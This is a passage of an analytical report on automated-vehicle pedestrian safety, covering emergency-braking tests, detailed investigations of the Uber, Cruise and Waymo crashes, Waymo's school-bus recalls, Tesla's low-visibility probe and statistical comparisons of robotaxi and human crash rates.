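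Carmakers have until September 1, 2029 to comply with the standard. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it, and in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and odd coming from a department that is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars.

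The track results give each side some support. The cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, far short of a standard that allows none, and AAA tested them at only 25 mph. But the 2023 Forester stopped in nearly every night trial at that speed, so at least one carmaker had largely solved that test six years before the original deadline.

NHTSA has also delayed adding pedestrian braking to the government's car ratings, from the 2026 model year to 2027, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Carmakers had complained that the agency had not published some of the test procedures.

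### Campaigners' tests of Teslas

In 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group, published videos of a Tesla running over child-sized dummies. The group said the car was using "Full Self-Driving", which was a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla demanded that the group take the videos down and called them "defamatory" and "misleading", according to NDTV.

Tesla's letter relied on a report by the news site Electrek, which alleged, based on footage from inside the car, that the software had never engaged during the test. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, may also have had a commercial motive, since his company makes operating systems for cars and, according to Carscoops, could count as a Tesla competitor. IOL's *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins* reports that a Tesla supporter then filmed a car slowing and stopping for a dummy and for a real child.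 YouTube removed that video.

Neither side's video shows how often the system fails, because a car that stops for a child in half of all runs could produce footage supporting either side. To estimate a failure rate, testers would need to fix the procedure in advance, independently record whether the software was on, and publish every run. AAA's report is much stronger evidence because it includes both the runs in which cars stopped and those in which they didn't, but it tested emergency braking, not "Full Self-Driving".

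### How far a good result carries

Five runs are too few to show that a car is reliable. A car that fails to stop 45% of the time would still stop every time in about one in 20 five-run tests.

Carmakers also know most of the test in advance, which gives them an incentive to design for it. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's head, Michiel van Ratingen, says "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars". Testing organisations use standard dummies so that results are comparable, but Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage software that works better for the dummies than for people who look different from them.

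Euro NCAP has begun to vary its tests, for example by moving the dummy's starting point or adding parked vehicles. It also awards points for handling pedestrians of different appearance, but it bases these on data from the carmaker's own road driving rather than on track tests. They make up 1% of the points in the crossing scenarios, so a car that failed to respond to pedestrians wearing reflective strips could still score very well.

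A test that only measures stopping also rewards a car that brakes too readily. Euro NCAP partly addresses this by requiring carmakers to show that false alarms are rare on real roads if their systems brake hard from higher speeds.

The results carry over least well to driverless cars. In all of the emergency braking tests, the tester sets the speed and holds it until the system intervenes. A driverless taxi sets its own speed as it approaches a row of parked cars, and slowing from 20 mph to 10 before any child appears would cut its stopping distance from about 10 m to less than 4. To test whether the car slows down, engineers would have to let it drive itself down the street without giving it a set speed or advance information about whether a child is there.

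## Investigations of crashes in which automated cars hit pedestrians

When a car with an automated driving system hits a pedestrian, its logs record what the system detected, what it predicted and when it braked, often to a hundredth of a second. Investigators have used such logs to reconstruct two crashes in detail, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Their account of a third crash, in Santa Monica in January 2026, is preliminary.

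### Tempe: a woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. There were street lights but no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental automated driving system that used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, presented the driving system's log in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

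| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
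| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected the woman from 350 feet (107 m) away. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the first section, it needed about 38 m to stop, so it had enough room until roughly 2 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian.

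The changing labels were the main problem because Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Without earlier positions, the software could not work out which way the woman was moving, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with a typical goal for that kind of object to predict its path. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The predictions therefore switched between a stationary object and one travelling alongside the car, while the woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

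Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because it did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-road.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and no alert sounded during the pause. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

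Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have taken more than a second to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the woman at 30 mph or more if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash. With the quicker build-up that Uber adopted afterward, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The car lost far more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it had detected the woman but did not predict a collision.

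The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them by slowing down enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

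Uber ran a simulation too, in which its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weaker evidence because Uber had revised the software after this crash. The revised version keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for people crossing mid-road.

### The operator's part in the Tempe crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. In a later test on the same road at night, a police officer in the car could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, so an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake.

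The agency also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked its video recordings of operators. The woman who died had taken drugs that can impair judgment. NTSB also listed her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as factors.

For driverless taxis, the findings about Uber's software are more important, because that software could have led to the same collision with nobody in the driver's seat.

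### San Francisco: the second collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators. Many passages in the public version of Exponent's report are blacked out.

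The woman entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal as a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan approached it side by side. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her and correctly labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted her path and the Nissan's, and 4.8 seconds before it hit her, the two paths were consistent with a collision. But the software only checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software kept losing track of her. It sent a brake command only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object in the road, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

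Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited until then would have had to brake instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, which gave the car's computer a long time to react.

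Exponent's claim about human drivers is better supported. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and need about another second to brake, so most would probably have hit her too.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) criticises the car for speeding up before any of this, from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph, while the woman was entering and crossing its lane. The car sped up because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but the extra speed left less room to deal with a surprise. Koopman argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California law on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks, which is debatable because the law mentions other precautions as well as slowing down.

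### Why the Cruise car drove on

After hitting the woman, the car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then moved off again with her underneath. Exponent found that it did so because the software had wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The software made this error because, just before impact, she was so close to the car that the lidars could pick out only her raised leg.

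Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never labelled or tracked them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which triggered a fault response. Koopman, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

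To avoid dragging the pedestrian, the software needed her correct position. Keeping the label "pedestrian" would not have been enough, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. As a simpler safeguard, Koopman also recommends making the car wait for remote staff before it moves again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

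Exponent found no broken sensors or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, and Uber's system reported no failures in Tempe. Both crashes therefore fall mainly under the weaknesses that ISO 21448 covers, rather than under malfunctions.

### What Cruise withheld

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging. Staff met several regulators and city officials that day, planning to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

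NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency and included it in the third, on November 2. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the company's driverless permits, saying it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, points out that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

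Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The episode is a good reason to be cautious when the only account of a crash comes from the company that holds the video and logs.

### Cruise's documents about children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about the risk to children. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) quotes a safety assessment's warning that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". Cruise wanted its software to distinguish children from adults so that the cars could be more cautious around children, but was reportedly worried that it had too little data on how children behave.

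The Daily Beast reported in *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* that, in one test, a car detected a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph. After a set of simulations, Cruise's staff could not rule out that a fully autonomous car would have hit a child. No Cruise car is known to have hit a child, according to Futurism. The Intercept reported that Cruise had reduced the number of driverless cars it ran in the daytime, when more children are about. This reduces the number of encounters with children but doesn't make each encounter safer.

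Cruise replied that it was "inaccurate" to say its cars were failing to detect children or to take appropriate caution around them. The claim about detection is compatible with the documents, since a car can detect a child and then treat the child exactly like an adult. Even a car that is supposed to slow down for children can't do so if its software labels them as adults. This mislabeling may also explain some of the low scores for children in the lidar benchmarks.

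The public has seen only the parts of these documents that the press quoted. We also can't know from one run with a dummy how often the car would have stopped.

### Santa Monica: a child between waiting cars

In the Santa Monica crash, an unoccupied Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl on her way to school at about 8:30 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the crash using video from the school and the taxi. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

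The earlier notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked. A queue outside a school is arguably a clearer warning than a parked car, because any vehicle in it may be about to let a child out. However, Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

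Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. She stood up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries. Waymo also says, based on a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

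If both drivers brake equally hard, at the 7 m/s² assumed earlier, the difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from braking about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is a plausible advantage for a computer. But Waymo's statement gives only the model's result, not its inputs. The company describes the model as peer-reviewed, but that doesn't mean anyone outside Waymo has checked how it applied the model to this crash. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to share the video.

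### Should the car have been going slower?

Waymo's model covers what happens after the child comes into view. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this leaves out the most important decision, which is how fast a careful driver would pass a school while parents are dropping off children. He adds that Waymo had particular reason to be careful because it was already facing criticism over its cars passing stopped school buses.

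A small difference in speed could have been enough. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, so Waymo's figures can be used to estimate the highest speed from which the car would have stopped in time:

highest starting speed = √(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

With the same braking from the same point, a car travelling below about 15.9 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. That includes 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier.

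This is an illustration, not a finding by either agency. A slower car would also have been farther back when the girl ran out, which might have improved the outcome further. She crossed from the car's left and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared it. Arriving slightly later might have let her pass, as in Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

If the car took half a second to react and Waymo's hypothetical human driver took 0.8 seconds, the human would have hit the girl at 14 mph, as in Waymo's comparison. With the same reaction time, a human driving at about 13 mph would have stopped before reaching her. So an attentive driver with ordinary reactions could have avoided hitting her by driving 4 mph slower than the Waymo. Waymo's comparison holds only if the human would also have been driving at 17 mph.

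In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers may pass that school faster. Measuring their speeds at drop-off time would show what is typical but would not settle the dispute, because Koopman's standard is a careful and competent driver, and typical drivers may not meet that standard.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28, 2026, covering about 3,067 vehicles. The agency will examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" and how Waymo's system is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. On March 3, NTSB reported that it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not yet determined the probable cause. NTSB took 20 months to complete the Tempe report, and at the same pace it would finish this one in September 2027. Unlike NHTSA, which is a regulator, NTSB can recommend changes but has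 no enforcement powers (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

### Why three crashes can't give a failure rate

In all three cases, the car detected the person before hitting them, according to the operator in Santa Monica and the car's logs in the other two. A benchmark that counted only missed pedestrians could have recorded all three cases as successes. The cars mislabeled the person, lost track of where the person was, made a poor prediction or, possibly, drove too fast.

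Crash reports can establish how a failure happened but not how often the same failure goes unnoticed, so they aren't evidence that cars rarely miss pedestrians outright. Investigators pick serious or prominent crashes, and when a car misses somebody who then steps back onto the kerb, there is no crash to investigate.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The tracking flaw may have mattered only in rare circumstances, or operators may have repeatedly taken over in time. A car without an operator would be much more dangerous in the second case, but one crash isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

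A crash rate per mile is very uncertain when it is based on a single crash. According to Cruise, the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the usual statistical method, one event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one per 200 million miles and one per 900,000 miles.

The count may also be incomplete. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reports that NHTSA called the total number of relevant incidents "unknown" when it began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. One reason, according to the article, was that the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by automated cars. Estimating how often these failures happen would require records from whole fleets, ideally including near misses.

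## Fleet records: school-bus violations, recalls and crash rates

All the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so a mistake that one car makes is likely to recur in others. Regulators look for such patterns in reports from police, schools and the companies, sometimes before anyone is hurt. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, researchers can also compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

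### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

When a US school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop arm swings out from its left side. Drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross in front of the bus, where it hides them from approaching cars.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency learned of this from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

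By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused and said its updated software now handled buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

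NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo had long designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

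Waymo's engineers identified the software fault in October and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The cars needed no further work because they already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's district said that five of its incidents happened in November, after Waymo had announced software updates. Some cars didn't get the updates until November 17, so these incidents alone don't prove that the fix failed. Later incidents are harder to attribute to that delay. The district reported another on December 1, according to *Waymo school buses probe*, and two more followed in mid-January.

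### Decision, detection and a wrong answer from Michigan

The recall report describes a fault in the car's decision-making, which better cameras or lidar would not have fixed. The car stopped for the school bus, so it must have detected the bus, but a mistaken prediction then led the planner to move the car.

According to Waymo's recall report, the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because a child in front of the bus may be hidden from every sensor until the last moment, as in the Santa Monica crash.

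NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 12 incident in Austin in which a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its stop arms out, but a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past.

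The question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, so perception may have played a part. But the car had already stopped and could safely have stayed there. The recall fix, as Waymo described it, stopped cars from moving off to avoid blocking other vehicles. It was not designed to catch a wrong answer from a remote worker. Koopman's suggestion that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision also works only if the staff judge the scene correctly.

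Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, which somewhat supports Waymo's argument that human drivers often do this too. That is a weak excuse, because Waymo can change the behaviour of every car in its fleet at once. The NTSB is investigating this incident and the others in Austin, and had not determined a probable cause as of March 2026.

### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one of Austin's 19 incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

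The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents, which NHTSA keeps confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. Based on Waymo's mileage figures, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in those two months and 135 million between the fix and the end of June 2026. If, for example, ten incidents happened before the fix and fifteen after, most would have come after it, but the rate per mile would have fallen by about four fifths.

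Waymo said the update would stop cars from putting the flow of traffic ahead of staying stopped for a bus, and a lower rate would still fall short of that. The later incidents could also have other causes, as the one on January 12 did. NHTSA will look into both possibilities, and opening the query doesn't mean it has found the fix inadequate.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car waited, which Waymo could calculate from its own logs.

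In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for a similar fault, because they might not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall on the same day concerned closed freeway lanes.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is more directly about perception. Tesla's driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), relies on cameras alone. The software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view and warn the driver.

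NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records include other crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Pedestrians are much smaller than cars, so they are probably at least as hard to detect in the same conditions.

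Tesla began working on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. In a separate notice, NHTSA mentions Tesla's public claim that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

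On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, reports that NHTSA has demanded an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", along with technical records and test data. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

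Nobody has published how many miles these 3.2 million vehicles drove on FSD in poor visibility, so it is unclear whether nine crashes is a low number. The count is probably also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes consistently. Redactions also hide parts of the federal crash records from the public (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

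Tesla also runs taxis that have no driver to warn. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that about 1,000 of these cars speed near schools while the lower limit is in force. The evidence so far is mainly a few social media videos and includes no crashes. In October, NHTSA began considering whether to investigate.

### What US companies must report

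US crash counts for automated cars come mostly from a federal rule called the Standing General Order. Since June 2021, it has required companies to send NHTSA reports of certain crashes involving automated driving systems, as NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) explains. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance.

The rule covers crashes, so companies don't have to report under it when a car illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody. It also doesn't require them to report how far their cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Without that mileage, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

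Until 2025, companies also had to report trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. An amendment raised the damage threshold for reporting in mid-June of that year, according to Waymo (2025). Comparing report counts from before and after the amendment would therefore make an unchanged fleet look safer. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison over time.

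Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. They generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't even then. Comparing Waymo's rate of all reported crashes per mile with a rate based on police records would therefore make Waymo look far worse than it is.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison that tries to allow for these differences. It takes the crashes it has reported to NHTSA and selects those in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments:

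- **Location:** Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in districts where its own cars drive most.
- **Unreported crashes:** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them.

Multiplying the adjusted human rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These are the results:

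| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Seven crashes is a small count, but the difference from 93 is far too large to be luck. By the usual method for rare events, seven crashes are compatible with an underlying average of 2.8 to 14.4 over this distance. If the human figure is right, the true reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is therefore between about 84% and 97%.

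This is better evidence about pedestrians than any detector's miss rate, because it covers the whole system, from sensors to brakes, on real streets. The detectors in the image benchmarks missed nearly a quarter of adults. Waymo's own detector may miss pedestrians in single frames too, but the rest of the system and the car's cautious driving evidently prevent most of the injuries those misses would otherwise cause.

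### Is the human figure too high?

The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities. Without the correction, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer. For injury crashes of all kinds, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

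The adjustment for location matters more in some cities than in others. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. If the adjusted human rate for San Francisco were twice the true rate, the reduction would still be 80%.

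Critics also object to using the average driver as the benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that these people are part of the traffic its cars replace, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may care most about the average driver, while a parent may want to know whether the car is as safe as a careful driver, which is closer to the standard Koopman applied to the Santa Monica crash.

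Careful drivers would have to injure pedestrians at about one thirteenth of the average rate to match Waymo's record. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it. There is some evidence that the age of the cars explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models.

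*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes other objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the campaign group that opposed the delay to the braking standard. One is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. That could make the figure for all injuries look better, but it can't explain the result for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

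The group also pointed out that Waymo had driven only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo answers, correctly, that the share is irrelevant. The number of crashes in the smaller group limits the precision, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. It matters more whether the miles are typical. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also includes no appreciable snowfall and doesn't adjust for the time of day. We can't assume the same reduction on an unlit rural road.

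### Who does the counting

Waymo wrote the main studies behind this comparison, supplies the mileage and has an interest in the result. The studies went through peer review, and anyone can download the data, including the public crash reports, and repeat the calculation. However, peer reviewers check methods and don't usually audit a company's logs.

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, is therefore valuable. The researchers took the crash reports that all companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases where the automation wasn't on or no real crash had occurred. They then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes met that test.

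Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same difference as in Waymo's own analysis.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it comes from about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance. IIHS counted crashes that only damaged vehicles as well as those with injuries, which may explain part of the difference between the San Francisco figure and Waymo's 90%. The location adjustment may explain some of the rest.

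IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. Large-scale concealment seems unlikely, because a company that hid an injury crash would risk federal penalties and injured people tend to come forward. But a company can report a crash and leave out the worst part, as Cruise did after its car dragged a woman. The IIHS researchers say that reading every crash description by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow, and they want better federal data on both crashes and miles.

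Neither analysis would quickly reveal a new fault. Waymo combines all its driverless miles since the service began, across many software versions. The school-bus fault appeared in one release and caused no collisions, so it did not affect the injury figures. A release that doubled the risk to pedestrians would also be hard to notice at first. Waymo averages one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, so a fleet driving four million miles a week would normally have one about every ten weeks. After such a release it would have one about every five weeks, and it could take many months to distinguish that increase from chance.

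### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. A standard calculation gives a rough estimate of how much farther they would have to drive.

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death of some particular kind. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the expected number is rN, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

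e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

If Waymo's cars had killed no pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, we could be 95% confident that their true rate was below 1.1 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles.

That limit is far too high to be useful. According to GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, more than 36,000 people die on US roads each year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate for road deaths of every kind is also about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Some 7,300 of those killed in 2023 were pedestrians, and in recent years roughly 200 pedestrians killed annually have been children under 15. With these rounded figures, the comparison looks like this:

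| | Pedestrians of all ages | Child pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths per 100 million miles | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| Deaths expected from average drivers in 271 million miles | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Chance that average drivers would cause none | 54% | 98% |
| Miles without a death needed to show a lower rate | 1.3 billion | 48 billion |

Average human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have a 98% chance of killing no child pedestrians. A record without such deaths over that distance is therefore almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars are less likely than human drivers to kill a child.

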